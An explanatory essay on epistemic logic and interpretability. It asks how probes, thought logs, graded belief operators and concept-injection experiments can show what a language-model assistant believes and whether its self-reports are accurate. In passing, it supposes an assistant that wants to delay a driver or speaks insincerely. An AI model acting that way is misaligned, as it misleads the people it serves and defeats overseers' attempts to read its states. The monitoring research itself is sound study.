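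The philosopher Yalcin observed that "the bridge is open, and it might not be open" sounds inconsistent, although standard modal logic permits it. Global consequence also explains this observation, which *Modal Logic via Global Consequence* (2019) discusses. If "might" means "for all I believe", the sentence is the Moore sentence again, p ∧ ¬B_s p, which no reasoner can accept.

But some familiar patterns of proof, such as contraposition and proof by cases, fail under global consequence. The step from p to B_s p is correct, but its contrapositive, from ¬B_s p to ¬p, is not, because it would lead an assistant with no view about the bridge to conclude that the bridge is closed. In proof by cases, the assistant may infer B_s q from q, and B_s ¬q from ¬q. It also accepts q ∨ ¬q, but it may not infer B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q, which is false throughout {w1, w2}. An engineer who gives the assistant the rule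 "from φ, infer B_s φ" therefore has to prevent it from applying the rule to temporary assumptions inside a proof.

One could try to save p → B_s p with a weaker notion of validity. Call a formula negatively valid if every internal model has at least one root where it is true. Then p → B_s p is negatively valid, because its negation, the Moore sentence, cannot be true at every root of an internal model. Aucher's thesis states this scheme for an arbitrary agent j, but it holds only for the modeller. If the assistant's only root is w1 and the driver there believes that the bridge is closed, p → B_u p is false at every root.

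Modus ponens does not preserve negative validity. Let φ be p → B_s p, and let ψ be B_s p ∨ B_s ¬p, "I have a view about the bridge". We have just seen that φ is negatively valid. The formula φ → ψ is also negatively valid, because if the assistant has a view, ψ is true throughout, and if it has none, φ is false at any root where the bridge is open, so φ → ψ is true there. By modus ponens, we could then derive that the assistant has a view about the bridge, whatever information it has. This is a good reason to build Int on the stricter notion, as Aucher does.

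### What each direction loses

An external model contains every agent's internal model, but extracting an internal model discards the information about which world is actual. If E = {w1, w2}, the assistant has the same internal model whether the actual world is w1, w2, w3 or w4. It therefore cannot tell from its internal model which of the four corresponding external models is correct.

The assistant is missing more when a driver is involved. Suppose it believes the driver has no view about the bridge, but he believes the bridge is closed because he heard so on the radio. The assistant's model need not include any world in which he believes this.

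To rebuild the external model from all the agents' internal models and the plain facts, Aucher adds a new world w_a in which those facts hold, then makes every root of each agent j's internal model accessible to j from w_a. In the example, the bridge is closed and the ferry is running at w_a. The assistant's relation leads from w_a to worlds where the bridge is open, and the driver's leads to worlds where it is closed. The formula ¬p ∧ B_s p ∧ B_u ¬p is therefore true at w_a. So is B_s ¬B_u ¬p, the assistant's mistaken belief that the driver does not believe the bridge is closed.

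This construction requires a description of what the agents believe about each other, as well as what each believes about the bridge and the ferry. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, give two models that agree on the facts and on every agent's beliefs about the facts, but differ in what the agents believe about each other. They also describe a model of complete ignorance, in which every agent considers every world possible and therefore believes that the others have no views about the facts either. A modeller who starts from this model is already making an assumption about nested beliefs. Researchers in epistemic planning nevertheless usually keep one external model for all the agents, because they can then predict the effects of a plan by updating a single structure after each action.

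Aucher describes one more conversion, for a modeller who wants to leave herself out of a formula. The modeller writes the formula once with her own belief replaced by something true and once with it replaced by something false, then joins the results with "or". If the formula contains several of her beliefs, she does this for each in turn. For example, (B_s q → B_u q) ∧ B_u p becomes (B_u q ∧ B_u p) ∨ B_u p, which is equivalent to B_u p. Aucher claims that the new formula keeps everything the old one implied about the facts and the other agents, both externally and internally, but this is too strong in both cases. Externally, (B_s p ∧ B_s ¬p) ∨ q implies q, because axiom D rules out the first half. The conversion treats B_s p and B_s ¬p as independent, so it produces a formula that is always true and no longer implies q. Internally, B_s p implies in Int that the bridge is open, but it also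 converts to a formula that is always true. An assistant that uses this conversion should therefore first write down separately the facts it believes.

### Three translation errors

An engineer might find that the assistant can prove B_s p → p and copy the formula into a safety document as a guarantee that the bridge is open whenever the assistant believes it is. This is an error because the engineer has dropped the belief operator that belongs in front of anything the assistant proves. The assistant can believe the bridge is open when it is not, since ¬p ∧ B_s p is consistent in KD45 and true at w3. The engineer can state only B_s(B_s p → p), which means that the assistant believes the bridge is open if it believes it is.

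The bridge can close without anyone adding ¬p to the assistant's list. Whenever someone does add ¬p, the assistant also accepts B_s ¬p, but a reviewer who concludes from this that the assistant will notice if the bridge closes has mistaken a global consequence for the conditional ¬p → B_s ¬p. The formula that exposes the mistake is ¬p ∧ ¬B_s ¬p, which says that the bridge is closed and the assistant does not believe that it is. This formula is also true at w3.

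The assistant can also wrongly predict what the driver will do. It accepts B_s p → p, and if it assumes that everyone accepts its theorems, it will also accept B_u(B_s p → p). It tells the driver that the bridge is open, reasons that he now believes B_s p, and concludes that he believes p. But ¬B_u(B_s p → p) is consistent in Int. The driver may believe that the assistant is sincere and still take the ferry, because he remembers that it sent him to a closed bridge last week.

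## Finding evidence inside the network

An interpreter translates an assistant's list of formulas by putting B_s in front of each one. A language model has no such list, so the interpreter has to start from numbers inside the network, usually the score a probe gives to a sentence such as "the bridge is open", and justify going from that score to B_s p.

Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that many theories of what an internal state represents rely on the information the state carries about the world, how the system uses it, or both. Either the information or the use was enough to rule out the reversed reading of the three-unit network. A probe that scores well on labelled sentences gives evidence only of information, and correlations are easy to find.

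Chalmers's example of evidence for both is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes to read from the activations which pieces were on which squares. They then changed the activations that meant "black piece on this square" to those that meant "white piece", and the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

### A log of attitudes

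Chalmers proposes a research goal he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes (states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case). His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

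Apart from the action, each entry names an attitude and a proposition, so it is an operator formula. Suppose the assistant can phone the bridge keeper and ask for the bridge to be opened. With G_s for "s has the goal that", a log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | believes that the bridge is closed | B_s ¬p |
| 9:00 | has no view about the ferry | ¬B_s q ∧ ¬B_s ¬q |
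| 9:01 | wants the bridge to be open | G_s p |

Written as plain formulas, the first and last entries would be ¬p and p, which contradict each other. Chalmers stresses that this distinction matters for safety, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is a war.

In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis suggested a format for recording beliefs: Karl believes, to degree d, at time t, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context. The formula B_s p includes only the believer and the proposition. The interpreter can add the time by keeping a separate file for each moment, but the degree needs a different operator.

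A complete log is impossible because, as Chalmers notes, a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The same holds in MEL, where B_s(p ∨ q) follows from B_s p. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, and not dispositional ones, which a network keeps in its weights until something activates them. Probes read activations, so they are suited to occurrent attitudes. But if an interpreter feeds in the sentence "the bridge is open" and probes the result, the probe may detect a judgement that the sentence prompted rather than one the assistant already held.

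Ordinary probes also need separate training for each proposition, on examples whose truth the researcher knows. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, reduce the training needed. From the input "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." they aim to decode formulas such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). As Chalmers describes the method, some probes pick out the people and their attributes, and another works out which belong together. A similar method could decode Status(bridge, open), and also the status of a tunnel, without a separate probe for the tunnel. It would not show whether the network believes what is decoded, because a network can represent what a bulletin says without accepting it.

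### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | Requirement | Test on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on subjects where the system should have true beliefs. | Score statements with known answers, such as which towns lie on the river. |
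| Coherence | The readings are consistent, and the method also works on logical combinations and paraphrases. | Compare the scores of p and ¬p, and of "p and q" and "q and p". |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects. | Train the probe on bridges and test it on ferries. |
| Use | The system relies on the representation to produce its output. | Push the activation for "the bridge is open" towards "false" and see whether the route changes. |

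Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to check. The accuracy condition still allows for false beliefs. An interpreter can validate a probe on the towns along the river, then use it to find that the assistant is wrong about the bridge.

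Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because on any usable set of test sentences truth coincides with other properties that a probe might detect, such as "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell, whose test sentences contained no negations. When the philosophers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing.

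Coherence has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a system's scores for "even" and "odd" should fit together. Burns and colleagues trained probes this way in 2022. If a is the score of a statement and b the score of its negation, training minimises

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)²

The first term penalises incoherence and the second penalises indecision. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 incur a penalty of 0.01. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.25, even though they are coherent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) makes this point with a coin toss. The training therefore pushes the probe towards a definite answer about the ferry even if the assistant has no view about it. The same paper suggests training several probes on larger groups of related claims. If the scores are still incoherent,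 either the model has no beliefs about those claims or the probes have missed them.

A probe can also be coherent while tracking something other than the assistant's beliefs. For example, "true in w4" is a consistent property of sentences, and a probe that tracked it would classify "the bridge is closed" and "the ferry is not running" as true, whatever the assistant believed.

Uniformity is required mainly for the interpreter's benefit, because it lets a probe trained on settled facts be applied to questions whose answers nobody knows. A system that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not read them from one place. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a limit of this kind in fourteen small language models. A probe that uses many dimensions of the activations outperforms one restricted to a single direction, and the gap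 grows with the share of facts the model cannot produce, which is where the interpreter would most like help.

The use condition is the closest to the everyday idea that beliefs guide action. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined test, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If an intervention makes it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. But the output also depends on what the system is trying to do. An assistant that wanted to delay a driver would need true beliefs about the bridge as much as a helpful one would, but it would act on them differently.

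### How language models did in 2026

Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four conditions in language models that generate text one token at a time, and presented the results in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on single attention heads, which move information between words.

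| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | strong in large models |
| Use | steering activations along the probe's direction reliably changed later behaviour |
| Uniformity | directions were consistent across domains after training on diverse data |
| Coherence | moderate across models |

The results were weakest for coherence. This matters more for a logic of belief than for a simple lie detector, because K, D and closure are all claims about coherence. An interpreter could therefore have good grounds for B_s p and B_s(p → ¬q) but poor grounds for deriving B_s ¬q.

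Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity so that interpreters can read beliefs in domains where they have no labels. If a consistent direction appears only after training on many domains, the important test is whether it also works in a domain left out of the training.

Mendozza and Søgaard find the results for single attention heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays roughly the causal role of one.

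### Truth directions and logical connectives

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked at one source of incoherence in detail. They trained a probe at every layer of four models from the Llama and Gemma families, all small by current standards. The probe computes

score = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations at the full stop that ends the sentence, and μ is the average of h over the training sentences. The probe learns the list of weights w, which is the truth direction for that layer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

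In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classed nearly all true sentences as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both plain and negated sentences.

Suppose the assistant takes the bridge to be open, and an interpreter probes it at layer 7. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" both get high scores, so the interpreter writes B_s p and B_s ¬p, a combination that axiom D forbids. A probe at a later layer would have given consistent readings, so the conflict doesn't show that the assistant contradicts itself. Poulis and colleagues explain the difference between layers by measuring two directions, one that tracks truth whether or not the sentence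 is negated and one that flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7 the flipping direction accounts for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10 per cent. By the middle layers the general direction dominates.

Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the truth directions and could improve how well a probe carried over to other factual statements. A log entry should therefore record the layer and the prompt as well as the score.

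Probes trained on conjunctions, which here join two claims about cities (for example, one about Paris and one about Dortmund), became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. When the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country, or do arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers.

Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, decoded the truth value of each half of a conjunction separately from that of the whole. When they intervened on one half, the truth value of the whole changed. This suggests that the models compute the truth value they assign to "p and q" from the values they assign to p and to q, which would support inferring B_s(p ∧ q) from B_s p and B_s q.

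The evidence has two gaps. First, the tasks that Poulis and colleagues used include no disjunctions. In MEL, beliefs about the parts of a disjunction are not enough to determine belief in the whole, since an assistant can believe p ∨ q without believing either half. Second, the sentences about cities are clearly true or clearly false, so they provide little evidence about a conjunction whose halves each get a score of 0.90.

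### From a score to a formula

The simplest way to turn scores into formulas is to pick a threshold and write B_s φ whenever the score of φ reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, p and q each score 0.90, and we can treat the scores as probabilities. If the two statements are independent, their conjunction scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The interpreter then writes

B_s p, B_s q, ¬B_s(p ∧ q)

No belief state makes all three true. The formula p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a tautology, so in MEL the assistant believes it. Applying axiom K twice to this belief, first with B_s p and then with B_s q, gives B_s(p ∧ q).

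The contradiction comes from the threshold, since the assistant's confidence follows probability theory. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 removes the contradiction for this pair, but a third independent statement at 0.90 brings the conjunction down to 0.73. Even with a threshold of 0.50, seven such statements cause the problem. Dropping the independence assumption doesn't remove it either. The conjunction can then have any probability from 0.80 to 0.90, depending on how often errors about the bridge and the ferry coincide.

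### Applying the threshold to worlds

One remedy is to use the scores to choose a belief state, and then read the formulas off that state. With independence, the four worlds have these probabilities:

| World | True there | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | p, q | 0.81 |
| w2 | p, ¬q | 0.09 |
| w3 | ¬p, q | 0.09 |
| w4 | ¬p, ¬q | 0.01 |

An interpreter could drop every world with a probability below 0.10. That leaves E = {w1}, so the assistant believes p, q and their conjunction. The result satisfies MEL, but it attributes a belief in the conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.81. With 22 independent statements at 0.90 each, even the most probable world has a probability just below 0.10, so the rule drops every world and leaves no belief state.

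A more cautious rule keeps the most probable worlds until their total reaches 0.85, and keeps or drops equally probable worlds together. Since w1 alone gives 0.81, the rule adds w2 and w3, and E becomes {w1, w2, w3}. E is never empty under this rule, and every statement the assistant counts as believing has a probability of at least 0.85. But B_s p and B_s q no longer hold, although p and q each scored 0.90, and only B_s(p ∨ q) remains.

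Suppose the assistant learns that at least one of the two crossings is out of service, which removes w1. The probability that the bridge is open falls from 0.90 to 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, while the probability that at least one crossing is available falls only from 0.99 to about 0.95. So the belief in p was strong but fragile. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs. It recommends treating formal coherence as a standard and measuring how far a model departs from it, so that a failure does not force us to abandon the framework.

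The cautious rule suits an interpreter who needs plain MEL formulas and wants them to survive new information, but it works poorly for predicting the assistant's next action, because an assistant that is 90 per cent confident in the bridge will probably send the lorry there.

### A graded operator

Dubois and colleagues offer a way to keep the numbers. They build a second logic on top of MEL, with an operator P for the probability of a MEL formula. In this notation their graded belief operator is

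Bφ = P(B_s φ)

which is the probability that s fully believes φ. To compute it, we assign each belief state E a weight m(E), called its mass, so that the masses add up to 1. Then

Bel(φ) = the sum of m(E) over every belief state E in which φ is true throughout.

Suppose the interpreter has these masses:

| Belief state | Mass | What s believes there |
|---|---|---|
| {w1} | 0.81 | p and q |
| {w1, w2} | 0.09 | p, with no view about the ferry |
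| {w1, w3} | 0.09 | q, with no view about the bridge |
| {w1, w2, w3, w4} | 0.01 | neither, with no view about either crossing |

Adding the relevant rows gives Bel(p) = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 and Bel(q) = 0.90. Only the first state makes the conjunction true throughout, so Bel(p ∧ q) = 0.81.

These are the same three numbers as before, but MEL's axioms hold in every row. The interpreter is 90 per cent sure of B_s p, 90 per cent sure of B_s q, and 81 per cent sure of B_s p ∧ B_s q, which is equivalent to B_s(p ∧ q). A problem arises only if the interpreter treats 90 per cent as enough to assert B_s p and B_s q outright.

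Ordinary probability would give ¬p a score of 0.10. Here Bel(¬p) is 0, because there is no row in which the assistant believes that the bridge is closed. The remaining 0.10 is the probability that it has no view. Unlike a single probability for p, the graded operator therefore distinguishes ¬B_s p from B_s ¬p.

In the upper logic, formulas can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and the value of Bφ is Bel(φ). The logic takes its "if … then" from Jan Łukasiewicz. If the first part has value x and the second has value y, the conditional has the value min(1, 1 − x + y), which equals 1 exactly when y is at least x. To write "the belief in p is at least 0.85", we put the number itself in the formula:

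0.85 → Bp

This is completely true in the example, and so is 0.85 → Bq. The formula 0.85 → B(p ∧ q) is not completely true, because its value is 1 − 0.85 + 0.81 = 0.96. These three facts are consistent.

The logic also has a graded form of modus ponens. If the belief in φ is at least r and the belief in φ → ψ is at least s, then the belief in ψ is at least max(r + s − 1, 0). For example, if p and q are each believed to degree 0.90, their conjunction is believed to degree at least 0.80. Each uncertain premise lowers this guaranteed minimum, which reaches zero for a conjunction of ten statements at 0.90 each. A long chain of inferences that is valid in MEL can therefore end in a conclusion with no guaranteed support.

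Dubois and colleagues also describe an optional axiom that gives a conjunction the same degree as its less believed half. The conjunction in the example would then get 0.90, and it would reach any threshold that p and q both reach. This would require different masses, for instance 0.90 for {w1} and 0.10 for the state containing all four worlds. An interpreter can check which version fits by scoring "the bridge is open and the ferry is running" directly. A score near 0.81 fits independence, and one near 0.90 fits the optional axiom. When each half gets 0.90, every assignment of masses gives the conjunction between 0.80 and 0.90, so a score outside that range points to incoherence or a bad probe.

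The graded operator seems the better remedy for a log that other people will reason from, but it requires more than one score. A probe score of 0.90 for p does not determine the masses, and it might reflect the assistant's confidence in p rather than the chance that the assistant fully believes p. To estimate the masses, the interpreter would need to take readings of several statements together, over many inputs. If the scores are too rough for that, the logic can still express comparisons. The formula Bq → Bp is completely true when the assistant believes p at least as strongly as q.

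### Is "believes" the right word?

Murray Shanahan objected in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If he is right, even a perfect probe would not justify asserting B_s p, at least if B_s means what "believes" means when applied to people.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth turned out to help them reproduce. Similarly, a network might predict text better if it represents which sentences are true. The reply answers the argument but does not show that any network has beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein accept. If no representation meets their conditions well enough, they think speaking of beliefs in language models would probably not be very useful.

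Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by widening the notion of an attitude. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. We can similarly read B_s p as "s's model of the world has the bridge open". The formulas and proofs stay the same, but the interpreter can no longer assume anything else that goes with human belief, such as understanding or consciousness.

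Chalmers also notes that, on many theories, what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings, so internal evidence alone cannot settle it. Two copies of the assistant, working on different rivers, could have identical activations while one takes the northern bridge to be open and the other the southern. The interpreter needs to know where each copy is deployed before deciding what p stands for.

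### Dispositions or inner structure?

Some philosophers doubt that looking inside the network is necessary. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a criterion from Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a language model believes P, as far as behaviour goes, if it consistently outputs P or something similar when asked directly. The researchers therefore ignored activations and used multiple-choice questions to measure how accurate and logically coherent the models' answers were. Among the Claude models, accuracy and coherence increased somewhat with size, but Claude 1.2 broke the trend and did best of all the models tested.

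A system's choices, like its answers, can be evidence of what it believes. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options described by graded attributes. A model fitted to some of these choices could predict others that were held out of the fitting. If an assistant's routes were as predictable from the assumption that it takes the bridge to be open, a dispositional theorist would have good reason to write B_s p.

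Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, but they argue that looking inside the network provides evidence that behaviour doesn't. When they wrote, they saw language models as systems that only output text, have no long-term plans and can't be tested with the bets economists use to measure human confidence. Researchers could, however, inspect and change every number in the network. The argument from limited behaviour is weaker for an assistant that books ferries and reroutes lorries all day, because it produces plenty of behaviour to interpret. Access to the network is still useful, since an intervention can show whether an internal state causes that behaviour.

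Neither approach would count a direction in activation space as representing a belief if it predicts truth but affects nothing the assistant says or does. Such a direction fails Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition and gives the assistant no relevant disposition. If an assistant reliably treats the bridge as open but has no single representation of truth, a dispositional theorist would say it believes the bridge is open, while Herrmann and Levinstein would say it lacks a unified belief-like representation. The formula B_s p is compatible with either view, because its truth condition depends only on which worlds the assistant rules out.

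### Stored or computed?

One complaint about that neutrality is that when an interpreter writes B_s(p ∨ q), a reader cannot tell whether the assistant stored "there is some way across" as a separate item or inferred it from "the bridge is open".

As with the two belief bases for {w2}, the difference appears when the assistant has to give something up. An assistant that stored only p also loses p ∨ q when it learns that the bridge is closed. An assistant that also stored p ∨ q from a separate bulletin concludes that the ferry is running and sends the driver there.

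The complaint is justified for B_s and also for MEL, in which the two assistants are indistinguishable. An interpreter can record the difference with Lorini's operator △_s for explicit belief. Chalmers's proposal also allows for recording it, through an extension called mechanism logging, which would include in each entry the internal process responsible for it.

To find out which entry to write, the interpreter can push the assistant's representation of p towards "false" and score "the bridge is open or the ferry is running" again. A drop in the score would suggest that the assistant computes the disjunction from p. If the score stays high, the assistant may have stored the disjunction separately or be relying on q, so the interpreter should repeat the test with both p and q pushed towards "false". Li and colleagues have shown that changing one part of an "and" statement can change the whole.

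## Recording what the system says about the world and about itself

A driver asks whether she can cross at the bridge, and the assistant answers, "The bridge is open." An interpreter who cannot probe the network has only this sentence as evidence, and it could justify three different entries.

| Entry | What it records | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| p, on the assistant's own list | the assistant's view of the river | the assistant takes the bridge to be open |
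| B_s p, on the assistant's own list | the assistant's view of itself | the assistant takes itself to believe that the bridge is open |
| Said_s "p", in the observer's file | an event | the assistant produced those words |

An outside observer writes the first entry as B_s p and the second as B_s B_s p. The two formulas are equivalent in KD45, but one can be true of a real assistant when the other is false.

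Said_s applies to a sentence and satisfies none of the axioms of belief. The interpreter can therefore record both Said_s "p" and Said_s "¬p" without contradiction for the assistant that told two drivers opposite things about the bridge.

### From words to beliefs

People and programs often say things without vouching for them. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models take this into account. They gave 12 models sentences spoken by Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what she said made sense. In one version, Robin was making a sincere statement. In another, a teacher had asked her to read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and add her own comment.

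Reading aloud raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the change of setting made a difference of only 6 and 15 points respectively. So the models distinguish assertion from recitation. But the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. A model can therefore judge Robin correctly without keeping its own assertions consistent with its beliefs.

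A route planner often recites. If a driver asks what the noon bulletin says and the assistant replies "The bridge is open", it has reported the bulletin, which it may or may not accept. The interpreter can choose between the entries as follows:

1. Always enter Said_s, with the exact words, the time and the question.
2. If the assistant was quoting, reading aloud or playing a role, stop there.
3. If it made a claim about the river in its own voice, and its claims on that subject have proved a good guide to what it does, add B_s p. A modeller who takes the assistant's standpoint writes p instead.
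4. If it made a claim about itself, put the operator formula on its own list only if some later step of reasoning needs it. From outside, that entry is B_s B_s p, and removing the outer operator requires evidence that the assistant's self-reports are accurate.

The third step also assumes that the assistant is sincere.

### When a self-applied operator adds something

"I believe that the bridge is open" usually adds little to "the bridge is open". Whenever p is true throughout E, B_s p is too, so adding B_s p to a list that already contains p leaves E unchanged. Speakers often use the longer sentence to signal doubt, but the graded operator expresses doubt better than B_s does.

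But no plain formula can express "I have no view about the ferry". A formula that did would have to be true throughout {w1, w2}, where the assistant has no view about the ferry, and so also throughout {w1}, where the assistant believes that the ferry is running. The assistant therefore needs ¬B_s q ∧ ¬B_s ¬q on its own list to act on its ignorance, for example by following the rule "if I have no view about the ferry, phone the ferry office".

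### Drawing conclusions from what one does not believe

A reasoner can also use the absence of a belief as a premise. Someone with no older brother may never have heard anyone say so. He reasons that he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knows of none. Robert C. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, modelled how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs in this way, and called the result autoepistemic logic. (He is not the G. E. Moore of the Moore sentence.)

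Let A be the assistant's premises. A set T of formulas is a stable expansion of A if

T = Cn(A ∪ {B_s φ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬B_s φ : φ ∉ T})

Here Cn gives the consequences in ordinary propositional logic, with each formula B_s φ treated as one more basic statement. T appears on both sides of the equation, so we start by guessing T, the set of statements the assistant ends up believing. We use the guess to answer every question of the form "do I believe φ?", add the answers to A, and derive all the consequences. The guess is right if the result is the same set, which makes T a fixed point.

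Suppose A contains p and ¬q → B_s ¬q. The second premise means "if the ferry were not running, I would believe that it was not running", which is reasonable for an assistant that receives every cancellation notice.

| Guess about the ferry | Answers added to the premises | What follows about the ferry | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no view | ¬B_s q, ¬B_s ¬q | q | no |
| believes ¬q | ¬B_s q, B_s ¬q | nothing | no |
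| believes q | B_s q, ¬B_s ¬q | q | yes |

The assistant therefore concludes that the ferry is running, and its belief state is {w1}. If a cancellation notice then adds ¬q to the premises, the assistant withdraws that conclusion and its belief state becomes {w2}. In the simplest model of learning, new information only removes worlds from E, so E could not change from {w1} to {w2}.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the conditional it depends on. If the ferry is cancelled while the feed of cancellation notices is down, the assistant still has no belief that the ferry is not running, so it keeps sending drivers to the quay.

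Premises that contain the operator can also fail to determine what the assistant believes. A theory may have no stable expansion, one, or several, as *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* notes. The single premise ¬B_s q → q has no stable expansion. If the assistant does not believe q, the premise yields q, so the assistant would have to believe it. If it does believe q, nothing supports that belief.

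The single premise B_s q → q, where q stands for "the ferry is running", has two stable expansions. In one, the assistant has no view about the ferry. In the other, it believes that the ferry is running, and its only ground is that belief itself. The conditional is an instance of the truth axiom, which every reasoner must accept from its own standpoint. It belongs to every stable expansion, because each expansion contains either q or ¬B_s q. An engineer can safely let the assistant derive the conditional but should not supply it as a premise.

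### Answering by looking at the river

Moore's ideal agent knows exactly which formulas are in T, but an actual reasoner has to find out what it believes. Some philosophers think it can usually do so without examining itself. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans observed that you answer whether you think there will be a third world war by considering the same evidence you would use to answer whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because we look through the question about the belief to the question about the world.

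The assistant can use this method too. When a driver asks, "Do you believe that the bridge is open?", it consults the bulletin, concludes that the bridge is open (p), and answers "yes". It has moved from accepting p to accepting B_s p, which is a global consequence of p. The answer can be right even if the assistant has no access to its own activations, so a correct "I believe that the bridge is open" is not evidence of such access.

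The method works less well when the assistant has no view. If it considers whether the ferry is running and finds nothing either way, it has to register that. A language model can always produce a next word, so it may give an answer when it should have reported ignorance.

The method also fails for past beliefs. An investigator might ask at noon whether the assistant believed at nine that the bridge was open. If news has changed the assistant's belief since then, considering the bridge now gives the wrong answer. The assistant needs a record of what it believed at nine.

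### Testing self-reports with injected concepts

To find out whether a model has some access to its own states, researchers need questions that it cannot answer just by considering the world. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan require a causal connection between the state and the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

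- The description of the state is accurate.
- It depends causally on that state.
- The influence runs inside the network, not through words the model has already written.
- The model registers the state as its own before reporting it.

An answer the assistant reaches by considering the bridge can meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. Lindsey says his own experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

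He put a known state into the network and asked the model about it. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a direction that represents the word's concept. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then added a concept's direction to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

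Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which counts against a general bias towards agreement. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model said it detected nothing, but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, its answers suggested awareness of the concept in only 2 of 50 trials.

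This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on the state they describe, although most attempts failed even under the best conditions. Opus 4.1 is now several generations old, so the 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of the rate in current models.

### Detecting a state without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They excluded garbled and off-topic answers when calculating detection rates.

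| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of naming the concept | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they fell back on common, concrete words. Their guesses should have at least resembled the right answer if they could read the content of the injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably tell what it is. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the concept word into the model's previous turn. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points but its detection rate by no more than 11.4, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different mechanisms.

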